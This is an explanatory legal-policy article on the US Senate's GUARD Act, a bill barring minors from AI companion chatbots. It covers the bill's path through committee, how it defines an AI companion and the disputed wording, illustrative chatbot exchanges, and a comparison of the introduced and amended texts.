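# The GUARD Act's ban on AI companion chatbots for minors

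## What the GUARD Act is and how it reached the Senate floor

The Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act, is a US Senate bill (S. 3062) that would bar companies from letting anyone under 18 use an AI companion, a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or an emotional exchange with its user. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it on 28 October 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's whole text, approved it 22-0 on 30 April 2026, and sent it to the full Senate on 11 May, but it has not become law.

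A chatbot is a program that answers a person's typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Early chatbots chose from answers their makers had written. Current ones compose each answer with a language model, software trained on vast amounts of text to continue a conversation, so even the maker can't know in advance exactly what a user will read. The bill uses this difference to define its broader category, the *AI chatbot*, as software that takes open-ended input and gives responses not fully fixed in advance, with an exception for narrow-purpose tools. The category includes general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which companies offer for many tasks and do not sell as companions or characters.

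A companion chatbot runs on the same technology but plays a character, such as a friend, romantic partner, confidant, or figure from a television series. It usually keeps its name and manner from one conversation to the next. Character.AI, a popular service of this kind, faces lawsuits from bereaved families, Medill News Service, the reporting program of Northwestern University's journalism school, reported in its story on the bill. The bill treats *AI companions* as a subset of AI chatbots and bars minors only from that subset. Its definition depends on how a chatbot behaves toward the user, so a company could be offering an AI companion even if it doesn't use the word "companion" in its advertising.

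### The four parts of the bill

The version that matters is the reported text, which the committee sent to the full Senate and which is printed as the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026). Its four parts are a ban, age verification, disclosures and new crimes, and they do not all apply to the same products.

The ban is a single sentence requiring a company to keep a user out of every AI companion it makes publicly available if age verification shows that the user is a minor. It applies to any *covered entity*, which the bill defines as any person who makes an AI chatbot publicly available to end consumers. A teenager who gets past the check does not violate the bill, and neither do the parents. Parents cannot waive the ban, because the bill has no exception for parental consent.

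To apply the ban, a company would have to require an account from everyone who uses an AI companion. It would have to freeze all existing accounts on the day the law takes effect and unfreeze each one only after verifying that its holder is an adult. It would also have to verify new users when they sign up and repeat the checks periodically. Asking users to tick a box or enter a birth date would not be enough. These duties would apply only to AI companions.

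The disclosure requirements are much broader. They would apply to every AI chatbot open to the public, including general-purpose assistants, and adults would see the same notices as children. At the start of each conversation, the chatbot would have to state that it is an AI system and not a human being. It would also have to state, at the start and then at reasonably regular intervals, that it provides no medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that users should consult a licensed professional. Companies would have to ensure that their chatbots never claim to be human or to hold a professional license.

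Finally, the bill would add a chapter on artificial intelligence to the federal criminal code, with two offenses. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or supply them with certain sexual material. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. It would be a crime to make either kind of chatbot publicly available while knowing of the behavior or recklessly disregarding it. Each offense would carry a fine of up to $250,000 and no prison term. Each violation of the ban, the age checks or the disclosure rules would carry a civil penalty of up to the same amount. Like the disclosure rules, the criminal provisions would cover all AI chatbots.

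A chatbot that is not an AI companion is exempt from the ban and the age checks, but its maker must still provide the notices and is still subject to the criminal provisions. Summaries of the bill, including official ones, often blur this distinction. *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, a press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, describes the disclosure duty as one for AI companions. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), which Senator Josh Hawley's office released the same day, correctly extends the duty to AI chatbots in general. The news site The Record published a correction on this point to its story *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, but the story still gives the maximum fine as $100,000, a figure from the bill's earlier text.

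### Introduction and cosponsors

Hawley presented the bill at a press conference attended by parents who blame chatbots for their children's suicides or self-harm. Some months later, he said the bill grew out of a conversation with Senator Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama. He recalled that after a hearing, Britt asked why Congress could never do anything to protect children, according to *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (Office of Senator Katie Britt, 2026).

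The introduced text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), is the bill as filed that day. It lists five cosponsors, senators who publicly attach their names to another senator's bill: Blumenthal, Britt, Mark Warner, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly. By 10 December there were eleven, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025). The bill tracker BillTrack50 showed fifteen in March 2026, and the reported text lists nineteen. Thirteen of those are Democrats and six are Republicans, even though the lead sponsor is a Republican. Some news stories give the total as eighteen because Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, joined only on the day of the committee vote.

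### The markup of 30 April 2026

A markup is the meeting at which a congressional committee debates a bill, amends it and decides whether to recommend it to the full chamber. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the GUARD Act markup, *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026), shows that the committee first adopted a manager's amendment from Hawley by unanimous consent, meaning that no member objected. It then voted 22-0 to send the amended bill to the Senate. Six of the 22 members voted by proxy, having left their vote with a colleague.

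A manager's amendment is a package of changes offered by the member who steers a bill, often after negotiation with colleagues. Hawley's was also an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces a bill's entire text. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) contains fifteen pages of new provisions. Among other changes, it confined the age checks to companion chatbots. The senators therefore voted on a different bill from the one the public had been discussing for six months. Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, reported that the committee released the amendment only after the meeting. The trade group NetChoice issued its objections before the markup, so they address the earlier text, though some of them, such as the danger of storing identity documents, also apply to the new one.

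All 22 committee members voted for the GUARD Act, including thirteen who were not among its sponsors. At the same meeting, the committee split 12-10 along party lines on several judicial nominees. Some senators who voted for the bill still had reservations about its details. Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, raised "questions and concerns" about what age verification would do to users' privacy and data security, and offered to help fine-tune that part. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, voted yes and then called for revisions, arguing that chatbots can benefit children and citing the Alpha School in Texas, which teaches with AI. Earlier that week, Cruz had introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which relies on parent-controlled accounts.

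Hawley told the committee that the bill was a "targeted, tailored effort" and described its approach to chatbots as "very modest". Duball reports in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that Hawley stressed that the bill does not ban chatbots altogether and leaves companies free to offer children age-appropriate products for learning and leisure. Hawley also said that he and his cosponsors could have gone much further, and that at times he thought they should have. His statement that the bill is not a complete ban matches the reported text, which bars minors only from AI companions. How modest the bill is in practice depends on how many products meet the definition of an AI companion.

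Blumenthal called the issue "a matter of life or death" and thanked the parents in the room, some of whom had testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025. He said Congress had learned from social media not to trust companies' promises to regulate themselves. He warned his colleagues that the bill was "not across the finish line". He predicted that technology companies would send lawyers and lobbyists to fight it behind the scenes, whatever they said in public, and would appeal to the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Britt urged the leaders of both parties to bring the bill to a full Senate vote quickly.

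### Why some accounts give another date

The committee's record dates the vote to Thursday, 30 April 2026. Medill News Service dated it to 29 April in a story that other outlets carried. The Fulcrum's version, *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026), says the committee acted on "Wednesday", the 29th, but the caption under its photograph of Hawley at the session reads 30 April. Mitchell's preview, *Hawley’s AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee* (2026), supports the caption's date, since it was written on the 29th and said the vote would come on Thursday.

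Reports that date the committee vote to May probably do so for two reasons. Some articles appeared days after the vote, such as PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026), which is dated 4 May and refers to a vote "last week". The committee also did not formally report the bill until 11 May, which a reader can easily mistake for the date of the vote. The name can cause confusion too, because other bills in the same Congress are also called the GUARD Act, including ones on elder fraud and robotics. FastDemocracy's *GUARD Act* page shows one of them, H.R. 2978, clearing a House committee 52-0 on 13 May.

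### What a place on the calendar means

Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, reported the bill, or formally returned it to the full Senate, on 11 May, and it went onto the legislative calendar as No. 406. According to the list of actions on wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act* page, he did so "without written report". Committees often publish such a report to explain what each provision means. Without one, anyone unsure what a phrase in the definition of an AI companion covers has only the bill's text and the senators' remarks to go on.

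The printed bill is easy to misread because it reproduces the introduced text in full, struck through, before giving the new text in italics. A reader who starts at the top will first see age checks for every chatbot and fines of $100,000, neither of which the committee kept. The new text remains the committee's recommendation until the full Senate agrees to it.

The calendar lists bills that the Senate may take up, but it does not set when or in what order. The Judiciary Committee reported another bill on 19 May, which became No. 410, and the Senate passed it by voice vote on 10 June, according to the tracking site LegiList. A bill leaves the list when no senator objects to considering it or when a majority adopts a motion to proceed. Opponents can usually debate that motion at length, and ending the debate takes 60 votes. VoterVoice's campaign page *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*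 still described the GUARD Act as "pending floor action" in September 2026.

None of these steps creates any obligation for a company. The bill would become law only if the Senate and the House of Representatives passed the same text and either the president signed it or both chambers overrode a veto. The duties would begin 180 days after enactment.

Representatives Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, introduced the House version, H.R. 8623, on 30 April, the day of the Senate markup. The House referred it to two committees, Judiciary and Energy and Commerce. The Office of Representative Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) quoted Foushee as saying that people under 18 should not be able to interact with AI chatbots at all, though neither chamber's bill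 goes that far. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026) repeats the Senate's introduced text almost word for word, so it would require age verification for every AI chatbot, as the Senate bill did before Hawley's amendment. If each chamber passed its own bill, the two would still have to agree on whose ages companies must check.

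## How the bill defines an AI companion

Section 3 of the U.S. Senate's reported text defines "AI chatbot," "covered entity" and "AI companion," and the ban applies only where all three definitions are met.

### Is it an AI chatbot?

The bill defines an AI chatbot as an interactive computer service or software application whose responses are "not fully predetermined". It must also accept "open-ended, natural-language or multimodal user input" and produce "adaptive or context-responsive output". Multimodal input can mix text with speech, pictures or video.

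The condition about responses excludes the older kind of chatbot that works from a script. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) gives the example of a program that recognizes the words "store hours" and returns a stored answer. It also describes ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching keywords to scripted replies. A modern product could invite teenagers to talk about their feelings every night and still fall outside the bill if its makers had written every reply in advance. The word "fully" keeps this gap small. If a wellness app guides users through exercises that clinicians wrote but uses a language model to compose the sentences in between, its responses are not fully predetermined.

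Almost anything built on a language model meets the basic conditions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the definition in the bill as introduced could include search-engine summaries and any question-and-answer tool that generates its replies. The committee barely changed that definition, so the objection still holds for the notices and the criminal provisions.

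The bill excludes a narrow tool from its definition of an AI chatbot only if the tool meets two conditions. Its responses must be "limited to contextualized replies", and it must be unable to respond "on a range of topics outside of a narrow specified purpose".

The bill doesn't define "contextualized replies". The phrase probably refers to replies about the setting in which the tool appears, such as answers to questions about an order on a shop's website. Since nearly every chatbot answers in context, most disputes would probably be about the word "unable". If a railway tells its chatbot to discuss only tickets, but a persistent user still gets it to write a poem or talk about loneliness, the chatbot is not literally unable to discuss other topics. A court might still apply the exception to a chatbot that reliably declines them, because almost no language model would meet a stricter standard.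 A company making that argument would need test results, because its instructions to the chatbot show only what the company intended.

### Who has to comply?

A covered entity is any individual or company that makes an AI chatbot publicly available to end consumers. The bill sets no minimum number of users or revenue, so a student who publishes a chatbot on the web is a covered entity, as is a large company.

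The bill defines neither "publicly available" nor "end consumers". A tool that a company builds for its own employees seems to fall outside both phrases. The answer is less clear when users get a company's product through another institution. The Congressional Research Service notes that Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, is now available only through a health-care provider, an employer or another partner. A school district might license a tutoring chatbot for its pupils in the same way. On a narrow reading, such products are not open to the public and their buyers are not consumers, but on a broad reading the pupil is the end consumer because the pupil ultimately uses the product.

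A similar question arises when one company supplies the language model and another builds the app. The app's maker clearly offers the chatbot to consumers, but the supplier can reasonably argue that it does not, especially since the committee removed the introduced text's reference to anyone who "owns" or "operates" a chatbot.

### What turns a chatbot into a companion?

One condition applies to every AI companion. The chatbot must act in a way that "simulates a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user". It must also meet at least one of three alternatives. The bill prints them under two letters, (A) and (B), but (A) contains two separate alternatives, which are easier to follow as A1 and A2:

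- A1 (affection): the chatbot exhibits "persistent responses suggesting affection or attachment directed toward the user".
- A2 (emotional disclosures): the chatbot engages in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user".
- B (persona): the chatbot presents "at least one persistent identity, persona, or character", and it also holds itself out as "a sentient being, fictional character, or social entity".

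The whole test then has this logical form, which leaves open for the moment how far the word "sustained" extends:

```
AI chatbot   = responses not fully predetermined
               AND open-ended input
               AND adaptive or context-responsive output
               AND NOT (replies limited to context
                        AND unable to leave a narrow purpose)

Simulation   = interpersonal relationship OR emotional interaction

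B            = persistent persona
               AND (sentient being OR fictional character
                    OR social entity)

AI companion = AI chatbot AND simulation AND (A1 OR A2 OR B)

Ban applies  = AI companion
               AND publicly available to end consumers
               AND age verification shows the user is a minor
```

The bill requires a companion to show a listed behavior and to do so in a way that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction. Summaries can obscure this second requirement. The Congressional Research Service describes a companion as a chatbot that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction and "may do this through" the listed behaviors. On that description, evidence of a listed behavior would come close to proving simulation. Under the bill, a museum's chatbot guide that always speaks as the same invented sea captain meets B, because it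 has a persistent persona and presents itself as a fictional character. If it only answers questions about ships, however, it doesn't simulate a relationship with the visitor and is not a companion.

The persona alternative is also uncertain, because the bill doesn't define "social entity". Many general-purpose assistants have a fixed name and a recognizable manner. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), reports that developers of all kinds of chatbots now train them to have an appealing persona or character. Such an assistant arguably has a persistent identity, even though it doesn't claim to be sentient or fictional. It would meet B only if it holds itself out as a social entity.

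Courts often interpret a vague item in a list by looking at the items around it. Next to "sentient being" and "fictional character", "social entity" would mean something that presents itself as a friend, classmate or other participant in social life. The argument for a broader reading is that the phrase must add something to the list, and that any program presenting itself as a partner in conversation is social in the ordinary sense. The opening notice that the chatbot is an AI system does not settle which reading is right, because a chatbot can be a fictional character or a social entity without pretending to be human.

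### Who would settle the unclear words?

The committee published no report explaining its definitions. The Attorney General could issue regulations to carry out the ban and the companies' other duties, but the Senate's text forbids regulations from imposing requirements the bill doesn't expressly authorize. A regulation could perhaps clarify a term, but not extend the ban. Federal judges also no longer defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute, because of the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

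On such questions, textualist judges concentrate on the wording, while purposivists prefer the interpretation that best advances the statute's purpose (Brannon, 2023, *Statutory Interpretation*). Judges also use canons of construction, rules about how legislatures use language. The Congressional Research Service notes in its overview of these canons that jurists disagree about which are valid and when they apply. Evidence of the GUARD Act's purpose is mixed. The findings at the start of the bill describe a danger to children, which favors a broad reading, but Hawley called the bill "targeted", which favors a narrow one.

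### Must an emotional interaction be sustained?

In the bill's phrase, "sustained" may describe both the relationship and the emotional interaction, or only the relationship. If it describes only the relationship, an emotional interaction of any length would count, so one sympathetic conversation could satisfy the simulation requirement.

The grammar gives some support to the narrow reading. The words "a sustained" appear once, before both nouns, and an adjective at the start of a short list usually describes everything in it. If the drafters had wanted "emotional interaction" to stand alone, they could have written "or an emotional interaction". The broad reading, under which a brief emotional interaction is enough, would also make the reference to a sustained relationship almost redundant, because a chatbot that simulates a lasting personal relationship will almost always simulate some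 emotional interaction. Courts try to avoid interpretations that make words redundant.

The wording also suggests that "sustained" modifies only "interpersonal relationship", because it is directly beside that phrase and each noun already has its own adjective. The missing "an" before "emotional interaction" is weak evidence against this reading, since the phrase makes sense without an article, as "emotional support" does. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley summarized the ban as covering companions that "simulate interpersonal relationships or emotional interactions", omitting "sustained". This is evidence of how the sponsor's staff understood the bill, but only limited evidence, because it is a one-line summary in a press release.

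The Supreme Court has divided over a similar problem. LawProse's *Last Antecedent Canon vs Series Qualifier Canon* discusses a sentencing law that listed aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse and abusive sexual conduct "involving a minor or ward". The majority applied the quoted words only to the last offense, while two dissenting justices applied them to all three, and both sides relied on the same treatise. The decision doesn't determine how to read the GUARD Act, because the qualifying words came after the list in that law and come before it in the Act. The narrow reading of "sustained" seems somewhat stronger, mainly because of the redundancy, but a company could not treat it as settled.

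### Does "persistent" apply to emotional disclosures?

A1 requires "persistent" responses and B requires a "persistent" persona, but A2, the alternative about emotional disclosures, does not use the word. If A2 still requires persistence, a chatbot would have to engage with a user's feelings repeatedly to meet A2. If it doesn't, a single exchange may be enough.

The grammar favors the broad reading. "Persistent" describes the "responses" that a chatbot "exhibits", while A2 has its own verb, "engages in", and its own object, "interactions". To apply "persistent" to A2, a court would have to read it as also modifying "interactions", despite the new verb. The best argument for doing so is that A1 and A2 share a subparagraph and persistence is explicit everywhere else in the list, so a reader could infer that the drafters were concerned with lasting behavior throughout.

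The manager's amendment, as the U.S. Senate published it, has a comma between A1 and A2. The reported text drops it, which joins the two alternatives a little more closely. The reported text also drops a similar comma from the provision on birth dates, changes "one or more" to "1 or more" and corrects a cross-reference. Together, these changes look like copy-editing, so the lost comma is weak evidence that anyone meant to change the definition.

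Without a persistence requirement, whether a chatbot meets A2 depends heavily on what users choose to reveal. A user who confides in a chatbot supplies the emotional disclosure, and almost any reply could count as engaging in the interaction. The simulation requirement is then the only real limit, so the meaning of "sustained" is crucial. If an emotional interaction must be sustained, A2 requires some duration even without the word "persistent". If neither word applies, one confession and one sympathetic reply could be enough to meet A2.

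In its response to the amended bill, EFF calls the new definition narrower but "unclear at the margins". Its main example is a customer service chatbot that recognizes frustration and responds with empathy, which EFF argues the definition could include. The definition would cover this chatbot only if a complaint about a late parcel counted as an emotional disclosure and a polite apology counted as simulated emotional interaction. The wording allows this interpretation, but a court could reasonably hold that "disclosures" means confiding something personal.

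### Is one episode enough?

A single conversation with all the necessary features may not make a chatbot an AI companion. The bill describes what a chatbot "exhibits", "engages in" and "presents", and English often uses the present tense for regular behavior, as in "this dog bites". The bill also refers to "responses", "interactions" and "disclosures" in the plural. On this reading, a company would have to look at how its chatbot normally behaves, and an isolated lapse would not make it a companion.

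The account rules support reading the definition as applying to products rather than to individual conversations. A company must freeze its companion accounts on the day the law takes effect, so it needs to know by then which of its products are companions. That would be very hard if the definition depended on each new conversation, because a product could change category at any moment.

The argument for the broad reading starts with the bill's lack of any minimum number of conversations, share of users or length of time. The definition's plurals don't set a minimum either, because under the Dictionary Act, a general guide to the wording of federal statutes, plural words include the singular unless the context indicates otherwise. A company with millions of users also can't easily describe emotional conversations as accidents, because it knows that some users will confide in its chatbot,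 even if it doesn't know which ones. A court could therefore accept that the definition concerns regular behavior and still find that a widely used assistant regularly engages in such conversations.

### Does one mode make the whole product a companion?

Some products combine different functions in one app. A company might offer a search tool, a writing assistant and a set of characters under the same login. If the characters are AI companions, the company needs to know whether it must bar minors from the whole app or only from the characters.

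One argument for classifying the whole product is that the bill defines an AI chatbot as a "service" or "software application", and most people would call the entire app the application. The persona alternative also refers to "at least one" persona, so a single character could be enough to classify an app that contains many other things.

The bill's findings, however, distinguish an AI companion from the application that contains it, describing companions as deployed "on social media platforms and in consumer applications". Findings don't create duties, but courts use them to interpret the provisions that do. The ban itself requires a company to keep minors out of "any AI companion" it offers and doesn't mention its other products. Where a company has kept its character mode separate, the better reading is that only that mode is an AI companion. Otherwise, an entire social network would become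 an AI companion as soon as it added one character to its messaging service.

Even under the narrow reading, the bill requires a company to freeze "each user account of an AI companion", and many companies give each user one account for all their services. Unless the company can freeze access to the characters alone, users who have not yet proved their age would also lose the writing assistant.

A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify because it often has no separate companion mode. Users can ask about chemistry and about loneliness in the same text box. A court would struggle to divide such a product into parts, so whether it counts as an AI companion would depend on how it behaves across all of its conversations.

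### No test of design, purpose or main use

The introduced text covered a chatbot only if it was "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated interaction, and the U.S. House of Representatives' version still does. The reported text has no such condition, and it does not require companionship to be the chatbot's main purpose or the main reason people use it. The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026), known as the CHAT Act 2.0, would settle two of the questions that the GUARD Act leaves open. It includes chatbots that exist for the "primary purpose" of simulating interpersonal or emotional interaction "across multiple interactions".

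Many descriptions of the bill add a limit that its definition lacks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute, opposes the ban. Its paper *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) describes AI companions as chatbots "designed to show empathy, ask personal questions, and provide emotional support", and includes personalized tutors and coaches. This description is narrower than the bill's definition because it covers only chatbots "designed" to do these things. It is also broader in one respect, because a tutor can show empathy without simulating a relationship.

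The Fulcrum reported that the bill distinguishes AI companions from chatbots like ChatGPT, and Roll Call contrasted companion chatbots with "more general models". The bill does have two categories, but a chatbot can belong to both, and the reported text does not exempt general-purpose assistants.

Read literally, the definition does not depend on what the company intended. An assistant used almost entirely for homework and coding could be a companion because of how it behaves in its remaining conversations. A user might also turn an assistant into a companion. If a 15-year-old tells a general-purpose assistant to act as her boyfriend, remember their anniversaries and say that it misses her, the assistant may meet A1 and B even if its maker did not design it for this. JCOTS describes a six-month study in which participants often experienced "relational drift", a gradual move from practical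 tasks to more intimate conversation. Under a behavioral definition, that drift could change the product's legal status without any change to the software.

A company could still argue for an implied limit. "Holds itself out" normally refers to how someone presents themselves to the public, which suggests that the maker's presentation matters more than a role that one user has requested. The word "companion" may also narrow the definition. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to treat a woman's attempt to injure a rival with irritant chemicals as the use of a "chemical weapon", even though the statute's definition seemed to cover it. The Court relied partly on the term's ordinary meaning. A company could argue by analogy that a spreadsheet assistant does not become a companion, in the ordinary sense, by once consoling an unhappy user.

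The committee's amendment weakens this argument. It replaced a design test with a list of behaviors, and courts generally presume that a change in wording is meant to change the law. Reading the design test back into the bill would undo part of the amendment.

There is also a policy reason for leaving the test out. JCOTS concludes that lawmakers gain little by separating AI companions from other chatbots that people use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and features such as simulated empathy. It cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a chatbot marketed for companionship. A law limited to products sold as companions would therefore miss most of the behavior that concerns its supporters.

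ITIF takes the opposite view in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), arguing that laws should separate purpose-built companions from general-purpose chatbots and exempt uses such as retail, where it considers the risk of emotional dependence negligible. It praises the CHAT Act 2.0 for creating distinct categories. The two disagree partly because JCOTS focuses on harmful conversations wherever they occur, while ITIF gives more weight to the burden of regulating products that rarely cause them. The GUARD Act identifies companions in a way closer to JCOTS's approach, but it would ban minors from using them, whereas JCOTS recommends safer default settings for minors.

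### Three invented exchanges

In the first example, a 14-year-old asks a general-purpose assistant how to solve 3x + 5 = 20. The assistant tells him to subtract 5 from both sides and divide by 3, and congratulates him when he reaches x = 5.

A 16-year-old tells the same assistant that her boyfriend has left her and she can't stop crying. The assistant replies that this sounds very painful, asks whether she wants to talk about it, and suggests calling a friend.

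The third exchange takes place in a different app, where a 15-year-old talks to a chatbot playing a starship pilot named Captain Mira. The chatbot greets him by name, asks about the chemistry test he mentioned on Tuesday, and continues their adventure where they left off.

| Condition | Algebra help | Breakup | Captain Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulates a relationship or emotional interaction | No | Depends on "sustained" | Yes |
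| A1: persistent affection or attachment | No | No | Arguable |
| A2: emotional disclosures from the user | No | Yes, unless "persistent" applies | No |
| B: persistent persona, presented as sentient, fictional or social | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Companion behavior in this exchange | No | Disputed | Yes |

The algebra exchange doesn't meet the simulation requirement or any of the three alternatives. Praise for a correct answer is friendly, but it doesn't suggest attachment to the student, and he has revealed nothing about his feelings.

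Whether the assistant behaved as a companion in the breakup exchange depends on the disputed words. The girl disclosed something emotional, and the assistant responded with sympathy and a personal question. That is companion behavior if a short emotional interaction is enough and A2 requires no persistence, but one conversation probably falls short if the interaction must be sustained. If she returned every evening for three weeks, and the assistant remembered her former boyfriend's name and asked whether she was sleeping better, the interaction would be sustained on any reading.

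The legal result can also depend on how the chatbot answers. If it had replied only with a crisis line number and a list of counseling services, it would still have taken part in an interaction involving her disclosure, but it would be hard to argue that such a reply simulates an emotional interaction.

Captain Mira is the clearest case. She has a persistent identity, presents herself as a fictional character and behaves like someone who knows the boy. The app meets B even if she never expresses affection and he never mentions his feelings. Removing her memory might change this, but a notice that she is an AI system would not. If she hosted an astronomy quiz and treated every player as a stranger, she would still be a persistent fictional character, but the case for a simulated relationship would be much weaker.

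The ban applies to whole products, so the 14-year-old's access to algebra help also depends on how the 16-year-old and others use the same assistant. If her conversation is typical enough to make the assistant an AI companion, the company must bar both teenagers from using it. The company could avoid this by changing the assistant to answer upset users with information and referrals, without simulating an emotional interaction.

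## What the committee's amendment narrowed, and what it did not

The bill that Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in October 2025 required an account and an age check from every user of every AI chatbot. The 14-year-old with the algebra problem would have had to prove his age before the assistant could help him, even if nobody considered the assistant an AI companion. The committee's amendment kept both requirements only for AI companions, and none of its other changes would affect as many people.

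| Provision | Introduced text (October 2025) | Reported text (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | Every AI chatbot | AI companions only |
| Ban on minors | AI companions | AI companions |
| Test for an AI companion | Human-like responses, and a design meant to encourage or facilitate simulated interaction | Simulated relationship or emotional interaction, plus a listed behavior |
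| Covered entity | Anyone who owns, operates or otherwise makes a chatbot available to people in the US | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available to end consumers |
| Age-check methods | Government ID or another reliable, commercially reasonable method | ID, age data from bank, device or app-store accounts, or another commercially reasonable method |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
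| Notice about professional services | At the start and at regular intervals | Same |
| Sexual-content crime | Chatbot "poses a risk" of drawing minors into sexual conduct or imagery | Chatbot engages minors in sexual conduct or gives them erotic material |
| Violence crime | Chatbot encourages suicide, self-injury or violence in users of any age | Chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors |
| Who can commit the crimes | Anyone who designs, develops or offers the chatbot | Anyone who makes it publicly available |
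| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas; any regulations needed to carry out the Act | No subpoena power; limited regulations |
| State laws at least as protective | Remain in force | Same |
| Severability clause | No | Yes |
| Start of duties | 180 days after enactment | Same |

The bill's official title still says it would require "artificial intelligence chatbots to implement age verification measures", which was accurate for the introduced text but is now misleading. All five findings now refer to companions instead of chatbots, even though the notices and the crimes still apply to chatbots in general.

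### Why the age checks matter more than the definition

The bill as introduced required companies to make every user of an AI chatbot open an account, check the user's age and classify the user as an adult or a minor. Companies then had to keep minors out of their AI companions. The definition of a companion affected only this second requirement, so a 50-year-old who wanted a recipe from ChatGPT would have faced an age check no matter how Congress defined a companion.

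The first step could also have kept minors away from chatbots that the bill allowed them to use. On the day the law took effect, companies would have had to freeze all chatbot accounts and restore each one only after its holder supplied verifiable age data. A 13-year-old without an identity card or a bank account could have lost a homework assistant that the ban did not cover, unless the company accepted some other method, such as estimating his age from a photograph.

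Rewriting only the companion definition would have left both problems in place. Changing only the scope of the age checks would have solved both for every chatbot outside the old definition.

The change also makes the companion definition more important, because it now determines whether a company must require accounts, check ages and exclude minors. A company that decides its assistant is not a companion has no duty to find out how old its users are. If a court later disagrees, the company will have failed to check the ages of any of its users, including adults.

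The amendment's relief for adults therefore depends on general-purpose assistants staying outside the definition. If a court read "emotional interaction" broadly enough to include them, their adult users would have to prove their age, and the committee would have narrowed the bill much less than it appears. Hawley told the committee that he could have gone further, and the bill he introduced did go further on age checks.

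### From what a company designed to how a chatbot behaves

Under the bill as introduced, a chatbot counted as an AI companion if it met two conditions. It had to give adaptive, human-like responses, which nearly every product built on a language model does. It also had to be "designed to encourage or facilitate" a simulation of friendship, companionship, therapy, or other personal or emotional interaction.

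The ban's scope depended almost entirely on the second condition, especially its verbs. A chatbot designed to *encourage* simulated friendship is one built to befriend its users, but any chatbot trained to be pleasant to talk to could count as designed to *facilitate* simulated interpersonal interaction.

The reported text replaces this design test with its list of behaviors. In a dispute, a court would therefore look mainly at conversations, rather than at the advertising, product plans and company's instructions to its model that it would have looked at under the introduced text.

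An app for practicing spoken French is one product that the amendment takes out of the ban. In each session, the app plays a new character, such as a waiter or a ticket clerk, and remembers nothing afterwards. It is designed to simulate interpersonal interaction, so it fits the definition in the introduced bill, and the ban would have kept a 15-year-old from using it. Under the reported text, a five-minute exchange about a train ticket simulates neither a lasting relationship nor an emotional interaction. The app also shows none of the listed behaviors, because the characters don't persist or express affection and the learner confides nothing.

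The change might newly cover a product such as a study planner. Suppose a company builds the planner to draw up revision timetables, using a general language model that remembers earlier sessions. Some students start telling it every evening how afraid they are of failing. It answers warmly, and the next day it asks whether they slept.

The company would have had a good defense under the introduced text because it never set out to simulate emotional interaction. A court could still have found that the planner's memory and warm tone facilitated such interaction, particularly if the company knew about the conversations and kept those features. Under the reported text, the company's intentions count for much less. The planner takes part in emotional disclosures over many weeks, so it may be an AI companion if such conversations are common enough.

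The committee also removed the reference to "therapeutic communication". A chatbot that guides users through exercises for anxiety no longer counts as a companion merely because its makers designed it for therapy. It could still count as one because of how it behaves, since people who use it are likely to talk about their feelings.

EFF's description of the new definition as narrower is right for the French app, but it may be wrong for the study planner.

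### Which companies the amendment releases

The introduced text applied to anyone who "owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" an AI chatbot to people in the United States. A hospital that ran an assistant for its own nurses would have been a covered entity and would have had to check each nurse's age. The reported text covers only chatbots made "publicly available to end consumers", and the same phrase appears in the ban and the disclosure rules. The hospital's internal assistant appears to be exempt from the age checks, the ban and the disclosure rules.

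The committee also dropped the words "in the United States" from this definition. The change probably doesn't extend the bill to foreign companies whose users are all abroad, because American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. A foreign company that offers a companion chatbot to American teenagers would still struggle to argue that the bill doesn't apply to it.

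### The two crimes

Both versions of the bill create one offense about sexual content and another about suicide and violence. Both also require prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew or recklessly disregarded certain facts about the chatbot, but the amendment changed which facts.

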